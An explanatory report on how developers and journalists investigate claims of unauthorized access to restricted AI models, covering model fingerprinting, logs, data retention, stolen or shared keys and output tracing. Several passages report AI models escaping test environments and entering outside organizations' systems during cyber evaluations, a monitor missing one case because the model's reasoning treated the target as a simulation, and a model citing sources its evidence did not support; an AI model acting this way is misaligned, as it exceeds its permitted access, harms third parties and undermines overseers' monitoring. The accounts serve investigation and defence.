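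Among 115 models, many of them small, this method picked the right one 81.3% of the time, and 89.9% with a trained classifier. Random guessing would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the correct model was always among the candidates.

### Resellers that serve a different model

A claimant can be honestly mistaken about which model they used. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* that researchers found more than 100 fake AI subscription sites, some charging up to $2,000 a year. A genuine Google sign-in screen helped make them convincing.

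*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without disclosing how they obtain it. It identifies 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tests three in detail, covering 24 endpoints. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

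To check these results, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served a different model. LLMmap, the main fingerprinting method, wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. At these rates, false positives alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24.

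It is less certain which models the resellers actually used. On two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than Zhang and colleagues would expect from a model of that size. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but GLM-4-9B may also simply have been the closest model in their reference set. The failed checks are better evidence that something was wrong than of what replaced GPT-5.

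A model could also pass a fingerprint check and still perform poorly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official version scored nearly 84%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. Weak answers therefore don't prove that a claimant used the wrong model.

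Tom's Hardware reports that buyers who request Claude Opus from resellers may receive the cheaper Sonnet or Haiku, or the Chinese model Qwen. It also says researchers audited 17 services but tested only three in detail. None of these tests involved a restricted model, but a reseller that advertised one would have a stronger incentive to cheat, since its customers would have no official version to compare with what they receive.

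### The missing reference sample

Fingerprinting is much harder for outsiders when the model is restricted, because they have no reference answers from it. The developer can produce as many as it needs, and should keep samples from each version because an update can change the model's fingerprint. A journalist can usually compare the disputed answers only with those from public models.

If the endpoint closely matches one of those public models, the claim is probably false or mistaken. Bruckner was not looking for a restricted model but found such a match. The answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those from an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner does not accuse Writer of fraud and notes that such results can have innocent explanations.

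An endpoint that matches no public model could be the restricted model, an unfamiliar model, or a modified version of a public one. It is also hard to detect that a model is missing from the reference set. When Hu and colleagues set their test to accept 95% of answers from known models, it also accepted 83.5% of answers from models it had no reference for. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%, and a stricter setting reduced it to 18.3% but also rejected 15.5% of the known models' answers. Such a test could easily attribute a restricted model's answers to a public model.

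Another approach is to compare two conversations. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same hidden instructions, including instructions it had not seen in training. Given one pair of conversations from the same source and one pair from different sources, the system would rate the matching pair as more similar about 77% of the time. With 50 conversations from each source, the figure rose to 94%.

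A journalist could use this method to compare a claimant's conversations with those of an approved user, if that user were willing and allowed to help. However, the method is meant to detect differences in hidden instructions as well as in models, so it might classify a vendor's testing tool and the developer's own API as different sources even if both ran the same restricted model.

Comparison with the developer's reference answers can also fail when two models are closely related. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so their answers to harmless questions would probably look much the same, and Anthropic would need its own records to tell which one a claimant had reached.

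## What can the developer's own logs prove?

The challenge test, like almost any serious check of an outsider's claim, ends with a search of the developer's logs. A log is a file in which a system records events as they happen. Separate parts of a model service write separate logs, so one request can leave traces in several places. The table shows what each kind of record can establish on its own.

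| Record | What it usually contains | What it proves alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Account, time, network address, and whether the login worked | Someone with valid credentials opened a session | Who it was, and whether they used a model |
| Permission | Which accounts could use which models, and who changed this | What an account could reach on a given day | Whether anyone reached it |
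| Request metadata | Time, key, model, result, and length of prompt and answer | A model completed an answer for that key | Who sent the request, and what it said |
| Prompt and output text | The words themselves | What someone asked for and received | Who asked |
| Billing | Amount of text charged to each account | How much the account used a model | Which user, and often at what time |
| Network | Addresses, times and volume of traffic | Two machines exchanged data | Which model answered, if the traffic was encrypted |

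Request metadata is the most useful record for confirming access, because it can link a completed response to a particular model and API key. The text of the prompts and responses is more useful for determining the scope of the access, since it shows what the user did with the model.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the format of a detailed log entry. For a call to a model on Amazon Bedrock, the entry can include the time, the account, a request identifier, the model, the identity that made the call, the prompt and the answer. Bedrock fills in every field except a set of optional labels, which the caller supplies. Those labels are weak evidence, because an intruder can label a call "approved research". The format has no field for the caller's network address, so these entries alone cannot show that someone used a key from an unfamiliar location.

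Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that the platform records the caller's address and identity only in audit logs, and the text of prompts and responses only in request-response logs. To show who sent a particular prompt, an investigator may have to match entries in the two logs by time and model, and on a busy system several requests could fit. If callers use a standard API key, the audit log attributes every request to one service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Requests made with keys for Google's "express mode" leave no audit log that the customer can see.

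### Reading a log

In an invented example, a contractor, C, uses a restricted model, R, through a vendor's system, which forwards requests to the developer. The vendor then withdraws C's permission to use R.

| Log | Time shown | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, requests | 15:20:14 | Request 1: C's key, usual address, model R, completed, 850 output tokens |
| Vendor, requests | 15:23:32 | Request 1 forwarded to the developer |
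| Developer, requests | 15:27:52 | Request 2: C's key, new address, model R, completed, 1,204 output tokens |
| Developer, requests | 15:28:40 | Request 3: C's key, new address, model S, refused |
| Vendor, permissions | 15:30:00 | Administrator withdraws C's permission for model R |
| Developer, billing | End of day | Vendor's account owes for 2,054 output tokens from model R |

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, by which services measure and charge for use.

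After correction for the difference between the two companies' clocks, Request 2 came 70 seconds after C lost permission. Both logs contain Request 1, and the vendor's entry is 3 minutes 18 seconds later than the developer's, although the vendor handled the request first, so the vendor's clock is ahead. Subtracting this difference from the vendor's time for the withdrawal gives 15:26:42 on the developer's clock. Without the correction, Request 2 appears to come two minutes before the withdrawal, when C could have sent it legitimately.

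The model still answered, perhaps because the change took a minute or two to reach the server that checks permissions. By then C no longer had permission to use R, and an outsider never had it, so the access was unauthorized whichever of them sent the request. The investigator should still ask whether another approved employee of the vendor had borrowed C's key, since that person would have had permission.

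The bill equals the total for the two completed answers, which is good evidence that the vendor's account received no other answers from R that day. Request 3 was only an attempt, because the server refused it. The new address could come from a second person or from C switching from an office network to a phone.

The investigator can therefore report that R answered one request sent with C's key after C's permission had ended, and that someone then tried and failed to use S. The logs do not show who sent either request.

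Most servers set their clocks automatically, so errors of several minutes are unusual. But two logs often show different times for the same request, because systems use different time zones or record different moments. For example, Google's request-response log records roughly when the response is returned, and a long answer may take minutes to generate. Because clocks drift, investigators should measure the difference using an event that both logs recorded close to the time in question.

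### Keeping the evidence intact

Anyone accused on the basis of a log can reply that somebody changed it. Tamper-evident storage makes changes detectable, usually with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An insider who controls the whole system could recalculate the chain, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. Even an intact chain cannot show that the system recorded everything.

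A developer also needs records of what its own employees read. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, describes a log of each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. Reviewers cannot suppress or modify the entries. If a restricted model's answers leaked, this log could help show whether an employee had copied them from a customer's conversation.

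Chain of custody begins when somebody exports the evidence. That person should record their name, the time, which records they copied, the source system and the search they used, along with a hash of the exported file. Analysts then work on copies, and anyone can check a copy by comparing its hash with the recorded one.

The export should include the tables needed to interpret the entries. The invented log shows "C's key", but a real log would show a string of characters, and only a separate table would link that string to the contractor. Keys pass between people and developers rename models, so investigators need the tables as they were on the day of the access.

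A missing table is especially risky if an AI system reads the logs, as is likely when there are millions of entries. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two language models saved logs from AI agents working in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it, citing a source labeled "in-3". Only a separate table showed that "in-3" was the bill. Without the table, the right response was to say that the evidence did not establish which record the agent had cited.

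Of the 64 cases, 28 required the missing table. One of the models, Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of those 28. In 22 of the 26, its answer matched the full record, so a reviewer who checked only for correct answers would have approved most of them. Both models gave better-supported answers when Yun and colleagues supplied the table, but changing the labels did not reliably help.

This was a small study of a narrow task, and the logs recorded agents' actions, not access to a restricted model. But the same mistake would be serious in an access investigation. If an AI system correctly guesses that a key belonged to C, and C denies it, the developer still has no proof. Investigators should make the system cite a log entry for each step in its reasoning, and then check those entries themselves.

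### Text that expires or was never stored

Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that, by default, the company keeps API prompts and outputs only for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these as of November 2026, three versions of Fable and three of Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires otherwise. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. A compliance tool provides a feed of account activity going back six years, but no prompts or responses from Anthropic's developer platform.

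Keeping text for 30 days can be too short. xAI's security team learned of its leaked key about two months after GitGuardian's first warning. Under a 30-day rule, the text from the first month would already have been deleted.

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, two months after the reported access to Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview is not on the list. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed what text it kept from that model. Under a 30-day rule, any prompts from 7 April would have been deleted around 7 May, about two weeks after Bloomberg's article. A developer should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it receives a plausible claim of unauthorized access, for every account and model the claim might involve.

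Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that judge whether a request breaks its rules. The developer may also have request metadata and billing records, which could prove that a request made with a particular key was answered. But these records would not show what the exchange was about, and an investigator could not search them for the text of a challenge prompt. The investigator could instead ask the claimant to send prompts of unusual, agreed lengths at agreed times, and look for that pattern in the metadata.

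Anthropic offers Covered Models under its older form of zero retention only with its express authorization. It has temporarily given some customers that option for the Fable models, but it does not list the Mythos models in the arrangement.

### Logs that a cloud platform holds

When a request goes through a cloud platform, the platform may have the evidence. This may be text that the provider keeps under the developer's retention rule, or separate logs that customers can switch on. The table shows the arrangements for Claude models in late 2026.

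| Access path | Who handles the retained text | What the customer can log |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API, or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Account activity, without prompts or responses |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Requests and text, off by default |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Caller identity and text in separate logs, both off by default |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, with retention set for each Azure subscription | Depends on the customer's Azure settings |

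Google also offers a version managed by Anthropic, for which Anthropic handles the data under the same policy as on its own API.

Customers cannot recover requests they did not log at the time. On Bedrock, the optional log covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime address, so a customer who turns it on can still miss access through other addresses, such as bedrock-mantle.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that logs of configuration changes are always on, but customers must enable logs of data access. By default, an investigator might see that someone had changed an account's permissions but have no audit record of anyone using the model. Missing logs also hampered the response to Storm-0558, a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft email accounts.

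Even a customer who turned on text logging may have only part of the text. Google Cloud lets customers record a fraction of requests to save money, and for Claude models the feature works only through regional addresses. If a customer records a random 10% of requests, a single unauthorized request has a 90% chance of leaving no text in the log. If there were ten unauthorized requests, there is a 65% chance that the log contains the text of at least one.

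The developer may not know whether it has its own copy of the prompts and answers. Google's documentation describes a tamper-proof system that shares them with Anthropic in real time for certain advanced Claude models. But Anthropic's more recent retention page says text from Google's platform stays in Google's environment. The arrangement may have changed, or the two descriptions may apply to different settings. Investigators need to know which description applied on the date of the suspected access.

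### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many companies in regulated industries found it difficult to use models with a 30-day retention rule. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative that it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative as combining zero data retention with monitoring for misuse. It entered public beta in November.

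Simple zero retention makes some misuse hard to detect, because an attacker can spread a task over many requests and accounts that look harmless individually. Anthropic also says that stolen customer credentials are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and outputs can go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and send any warnings to the customer.

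Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each warning is a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations. The cloud company runs the monitoring on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

The system can therefore leave good evidence, but the customer holds much of it. If someone claims to have used a restricted model through a bank's account, Anthropic cannot search the stored text for a challenge prompt and has to ask the bank to do it. The bank can also check its Safety Cases and its records of who opened the storage. This should work well if the bank had a key stolen, but less well if its own employees are suspects, because their employer controls both the text and the keys needed to read it.

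The absence of a Safety Case is weak evidence that no outsider got in. The monitoring screens for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Somebody who borrowed a login to build simple websites, as the Discord group reportedly did, might not trigger an alert.

OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI would then learn of a possible problem directly, but would still need the customer's help to find out what happened.

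### When "we found nothing" means something

An empty search is evidence against unauthorized access only to the extent that the search would have found it. If *p* is the probability of access before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% probability that unauthorized access occurred, then searches the logs and finds nothing. If the search would catch 90% of cases, the probability falls to about 4%. If it would catch only half, the probability is still about 18%.

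The detection rate is often lower than it seems, because a search finds an intrusion only if the logs cover the access path, the records still exist and the search can distinguish the intruder's activity from legitimate use. If these conditions have independent probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%, the detection rate is 68%. An empty search would then lower a 30% probability of unauthorized access to about 12%.

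A developer can estimate part of this rate by sending test requests that imitate an intruder and asking a separate team to find them. Finding 18 out of 20 suggests a rate of 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Real intruders may also be harder to find than the imitations. A second search adds little if it misses the same logs as the first.

Anthropic's 2026 searches for cases in which its own models had entered other organizations' systems show how a large search can be incomplete. Anthropic had to find a few rare events in a huge number of records and decide whether it had found them all. A developer looking for outsiders' use of a restricted model faces a similar problem.

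Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything, so a lack of complaints would have been poor evidence that nothing had happened.

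Anthropic reported 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but there were others. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look as it goes. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. When it scanned the missing transcripts, it found a fourth incident, from January. The main weakness was therefore the search's coverage, which a more careful reading of the original transcripts would not have fixed.

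Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The results were published on 9 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

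Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The result is good evidence that the search was not very poor, but it doesn't show whether the search was decent or excellent. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the search.

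The material AI reviewers read can mislead them. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the known incidents, one type would have missed the case involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as only a simulation. An intruder might similarly describe a series of requests as an approved security test.

A search for outsiders using a restricted model would probably be harder. A borrowed login leaves no sign as distinctive as a public network address, and a 30-day retention period would have ended long before an incident from January came to light in August. Anthropic has not described the search behind its April assurance, so the public cannot tell whether that search was closer to the 90% case or the 50% case.

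## How do investigators tell a stolen, shared or fraudulent account from a legitimate one?

Unusual activity found in a log search usually belongs to one account. Someone may have stolen the credential, or the owner may have lent it. An approved person may have exceeded their permission, or someone may have opened the account under a false identity. In all four situations the server accepts a valid credential and the model answers, so the log entries can look the same.

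Whether an account was stolen, shared or fraudulent affects the scope of the investigation as well as who is to blame. A thief who took one key may have taken others from the same computer. If the owner lent out a login, they can often say who used it. If the account holder lied about who they were, even requests that looked normal are suspect.

| Situation | Signs that favor it | Innocent explanations | What would help settle it |
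|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | New location, device and software at the same time, while the owner's normal use continues | Travel, a new laptop, a job that now runs on a cloud server | The owner's own records of requests; a copy of the key in public code or a collection of stolen passwords |
| Lent credential | Two steady patterns of use, with different hours or subjects, for weeks | A shared service account, or an assistant working for the owner | Messages in which the owner passes on the login |
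| Approved person exceeding permission | The usual device, place and hours, but a new model or subject | A new assignment, or unclear rules | The written permission and the account's settings on that day |
| False identity | A new account with heavy use from the start, and personal or payment details that match other accounts | A new company, a user who values privacy, a purchasing agent who pays for several clients | A check with the claimed employer, through contact details the applicant did not supply |

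### Signs of another user

An account may have only one user even if it shows a sign-in from London and another from Singapore 40 minutes later, though nobody could travel the nearly 11,000 km between them in that time. Many companies route employees' traffic through a distant office, and a virtual private network (VPN) makes users appear to be wherever its server is. An automated job can also run in Singapore while its owner works in London.

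Simultaneous sessions are ambiguous because a person can type in a chat window while a script sends requests in the background. Two long conversations at once on unrelated subjects, both with the pauses and corrections of someone typing, are harder to attribute to one person. New software may be an update, and activity at 3 a.m. may come from a scheduled job or someone working to a deadline. A change of subject can be more revealing, but people start new projects, and investigators can see the change only if they have the text of the conversations. A new payment card might belong to a reseller or replace one that expired.

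Shared service accounts probably cause the most confusion, because their legitimate requests can arrive at all hours and from several offices. An investigator who does not know that an account is shared may mistake this pattern for theft.

A combination of signs is more useful than a single one, especially when they appear in a suspicious order. Microsoft's *Storm 2949 turned compromised identity into cloud wide breach* (2026) describes an intruder who probably tricked employees into approving fraudulent sign-in prompts. The intruder then set up an authenticator app, which approves future sign-ins, on their own device and locked the real users out. A new authenticator alone may only mean that the user bought a new phone. An innocent explanation is much harder to find if the account's owner then reports being unable to sign in and the same sequence happens to several IT staff and senior leaders.

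Alerts based on a single sign also produce many false alarms. For example, a restricted model might have 2,000 approved accounts, two of them stolen. If an alert for sign-ins from a new country flags both stolen accounts and 5% of the others in a month, only about 2% of the roughly 102 flagged accounts will be stolen.

The account's owner is usually the best person to ask, but an owner who lent a login has reason to say someone stole it. Investigators should ask what the owner was doing at the time before revealing what the logs contain. They can also compare the developer's log with the owner's records. If the owner's software recorded 9,400 requests and the developer's log has 9,950 for the same key and period, investigators need to account for the other 550.

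Investigators can also replace the key and see whether the strange requests continue. If they resume under the new key, the owner may be sharing it, or a thief may still control the owner's computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes malware that posed as popular AI tools and kept collecting login sessions after victims had reset their credentials. If the requests stop, the old key may have leaked, or an owner who was lending it may have become nervous and stopped.

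### Stolen keys in Anthropic's September 2026 report

The intruders in the report included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During several break-ins, they stole their victims' AI keys. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, and to develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

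Under a 30-day retention rule, the text of the first requests would begin to disappear about nine days after the last one.

Another intruder, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public software packages for keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them, so the stolen use blended in with the owners' traffic. An investigator looking for a sudden jump in one key's use could easily miss this. An investigator who compared each key's use with its owner's records would be more likely to find it, if those records existed.

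A Russian-speaking group's stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group switched its attacks from its own keys to the stolen ones, and later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach the pre-release model failed. Investigators can look for this kind of switch, because if a distinctive task stops on one account and continues on another a minute later, the same person may well be using both.

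In all of these cases the thieves took keys from customers, and Anthropic found no compromise of its own systems. The cyber operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the report is evidence of how thieves use stolen AI keys, but not evidence that anyone used one to reach a restricted model.

### Testers who gave away access to Sora

A shared account can have far more users than a stolen one. On 26 November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, gave the public access to it through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They posted it with an open letter accusing OpenAI of using artists for publicity, according to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. The page's code sent requests to OpenAI's Sora service with fixed login data, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest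 unpaid work* (2024). Anyone who used the page could therefore make videos as if they were an approved tester.

SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024) reports that OpenAI blocked the access after about three hours. It apparently did so by shutting out all early users, including those not involved in the protest. Perhaps it could not immediately tell which credentials the page was using, or did not want to wait to find out. OpenAI told Fortune that it had paused access "while we look into this", but PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) says the company would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine.

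Without the open letter, this would have looked like a stolen key, because requests on unrelated subjects would have arrived from an unfamiliar server in far greater numbers than one tester would normally send. The letter makes lending a much better explanation than theft, though it does not prove that every tester whose credentials were in the code had agreed to share them. OpenAI could probably identify those testers from its logs, but it would have needed Hugging Face's records to count the members of the public who used their credentials.

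The reported access to Mythos Preview is harder to classify because the contractor may have lent access, exceeded their own permission or had a login stolen, and many log entries would be the same in each case. Since the contractor's job was to evaluate models, even the simple websites the group reportedly built could have looked like ordinary work.

### Accounts opened under false identities

An account opened under a false identity has no earlier pattern of legitimate use for comparison, so investigators have to look at how it was opened. In 2026, Microsoft sued people who it says created more than 580 fraudulent tenants, or customer accounts, in its cloud. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), the complaint alleges that they used these accounts to reach a service that certifies software as trustworthy, then sold the certificates to criminals to disguise malware. Each tenant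 might have passed as a small new company if nobody had compared it with the others.

False accounts can also be common enough to change what an investigator should expect. When Microsoft and its partner Arkose Labs acted against fraudulent sign-ups in 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. Microsoft says the drop closely matched the share of sign-ups that it or its partners later identified as abusive. That share should be much lower for a restricted model whose developer vets each applicant, depending on how good the vetting is.

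The volume and variety of an account's requests can reveal more about what kind of user is behind it than its disguise does. Anthropic describes a virologist who connected from an unsupported region through rented US servers, with an automatically generated email name. Over several weeks, the virologist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a single line of research. Another account also had a random email address and used anonymizing US servers, but it carried tens of thousands of messages within days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

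### Linking accounts into a group

The operator of the reseller's account had signed in through proxies (servers that forward other people's traffic) that a banned group of accounts had also used. Investigators look for shared features like this to find the rest of an operation. They list each account's features, check how many unrelated accounts share them, and connect accounts that have rare features or rare combinations in common. They then examine each connected group for signs of a common operator.

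A single shared feature is weak evidence because unrelated people have many features in common. Thousands of employees may use one office's network address, and criminals buy proxies, stolen cards and ready-made accounts from the same suppliers. In one of the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported, a pool of fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Groups can also grow by accident. If account A shares a proxy with B, B shares a card with C, and C shares a phone number with D, the software may put all four in one group although A and D have nothing in common. Investigators should therefore test whether the accounts in a group are still linked when they ignore its most common feature.

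In an invented example, an investigator suspects that the same person runs accounts A and B, which share four features. The table gives the chance that an unrelated account would match A on each feature. The right-hand column is for the case where everyone in A's address range is a customer of one vendor, whose tool tends to determine the other three features.

| Shared feature | Chance if features are independent | Chance if they come from one vendor's tool |
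|---|---|---|
| Network address range | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Unusual software version | 1 in 50 | 9 in 10, given the same address range |
| Active only from 2 to 6 a.m. | 1 in 10 | 8 in 10, given both matches above |
| First digits of the payment card | 1 in 25 | 5 in 10, given all three matches above |
| All four | 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 56 |

If the matches are independent, the investigator can multiply the chances in the middle column. Suppose a tip had already put the probability of a common operator at 10%, and that a common operator would produce all four matches half the time. The matches would then raise that probability to over 99.9%.

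But if the vendor installs the same software for its customers, runs their jobs overnight and issues many of them payment cards, the four matches are mostly one fact counted four times, and the probability rises only to about 76%. That would justify looking more closely at B, but an investigator who accused its owner would have about a one in four chance of being wrong.

Comparing every account with every other can produce coincidental matches, even when the features are independent. A set of 10,000 unrelated accounts contains about 50 million pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 250,000 chance of matching on all four features, around 200 pairs will match by coincidence. A match between two accounts that the investigator already suspected is therefore much stronger evidence than the same match found by comparing all the accounts.

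The best check on whether shared features link accounts is to count how often the whole combination occurs among accounts that the developer knows to be unrelated, preferably customers of the same vendor. Investigators can also look for shared features that the vendor's tool does not control, such as a recovery phone number or an identical spelling mistake in a long prompt. A lack of shared features is weaker evidence that accounts are unrelated, since a careful operator will buy a separate proxy and card for each one.

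### How Microsoft identified people in Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows that tracing a stolen key to a named person can take a lot of work. The network used stolen keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to customers who meet its eligibility criteria. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, then investigated and found that the keys had been stolen.

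What the users made, rather than where they signed in, seems to have exposed them. The service had filters for harmful content and a system that looked for patterns of abuse. However, the complaint also lists three users who gained access but did not appear to create anything against Microsoft's rules. Monitoring for harmful content alone would probably have missed them.

Microsoft could not say exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, says the group took exposed credentials from public websites. According to slides on the National Conference of State Legislatures website, Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers. That figure does not show how many keys the group had used.

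A user typed a request into a program called de3u, which sent it to a proxy that the group ran. The proxy forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key and imitated a legitimate customer's software. Microsoft's records would therefore have pointed to the key's owner and the proxy, not to the user. But the proxy also logged prompts and saved images to a computer at an Amazon Web Services address, so the group was keeping evidence about its customers.

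Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants on 19 December 2024, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports. US courts often allow a plaintiff to sue "John Does" and name them later. A federal judge authorized Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, which let the company gather more evidence.

The seizure and the unsealing of the court papers in January 2025 prompted members to talk. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces posts from channels the company was monitoring, in which people guessed at the defendants' identities. One post claimed that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked a first name on code-sharing sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members blaming one another, and one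 email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

These were useful leads but poor proof, because the writers had reason to shift the blame and many people share a first name. The amended complaint offers a stronger kind of link, alleging that particular people had access to, or control of, code repositories, proxy domains and stolen keys used in the scheme. It says Microsoft identified them through "investigation and discovery", but does not set out all the evidence for each identification.

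On 27 February 2025, seven months after discovering the misuse, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It still listed several users only by alias or country. No judgment in the case appears to be public, so the claims against the four remain allegations.

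## Can the output itself show which model and which user produced it?

Sometimes an investigator has no suspect account, only text that someone says came from a restricted model. It might be an exploit posted on a forum or an answer that a source passed to a journalist. The developer can search its records for the text, check whether its model would have produced it, or look for a mark that the model left in the text.

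### Searching stored outputs

The most direct method is to search the stored outputs for an unusual phrase from the text. An exact match usually identifies the request, the account that made it, and the time. The search fails if somebody has reworded the text.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested a search that tolerates rewording. The developer compares the suspect text with every stored output and reports a match if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold. Krishna and colleagues used a rewriting model called DIPPER to paraphrase 2,000 passages, then searched for matches among 15 million stored outputs. The search found 97% of the paraphrases in a set drawn from books and 80% in a set drawn from Wikipedia. It wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. Scoring similarity by shared words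 worked better than comparing meanings.

Success depended heavily on the length of the text. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when given only 20 words, and its detection rate leveled off at about 50 words. The rate also fell as the archive grew. On the Wikipedia texts, it dropped from 90% with one million outputs to 80% with 15 million, and a large developer today would have many more than that.

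Repeated rewriting is a more serious problem. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* describes a later experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. It is unclear how much of the original meaning survived. A leaker who wants working instructions, or wants to prove access, has a reason not to garble the text.

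The 1% error rate applies to human-written text. Another AI model's answer to the same question may resemble a stored output more closely than a person's writing would, so the error rate could be higher in a real case. An investigator should compare the two texts for shared details that the question did not call for, such as an invented name or a mistake.

Even an exact match with a stored output shows only where the text came from. An approved user may have published the answer in a security report, and the person claiming access may have copied it from there. The search also works only while somebody still has the outputs.

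### Recomputing the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software then picks one partly at random. Many systems do this by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest value of *s*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the token's score, *g*ᵢ is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The noise comes from a seed, a number that produces the same "random" sequence each time. A developer that knows the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore check whether its model would have written a particular answer.

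*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test called Token-DiFR. The tester runs the prompt and the disputed answer through the model together, recreates the noise from the seed, and checks whether each token is the one the model would have picked at that point. Each check continues from the disputed text, so one mismatch does not throw off the later checks. More than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was right, and a wrong seed was usually detectable within 100 to 500 tokens.

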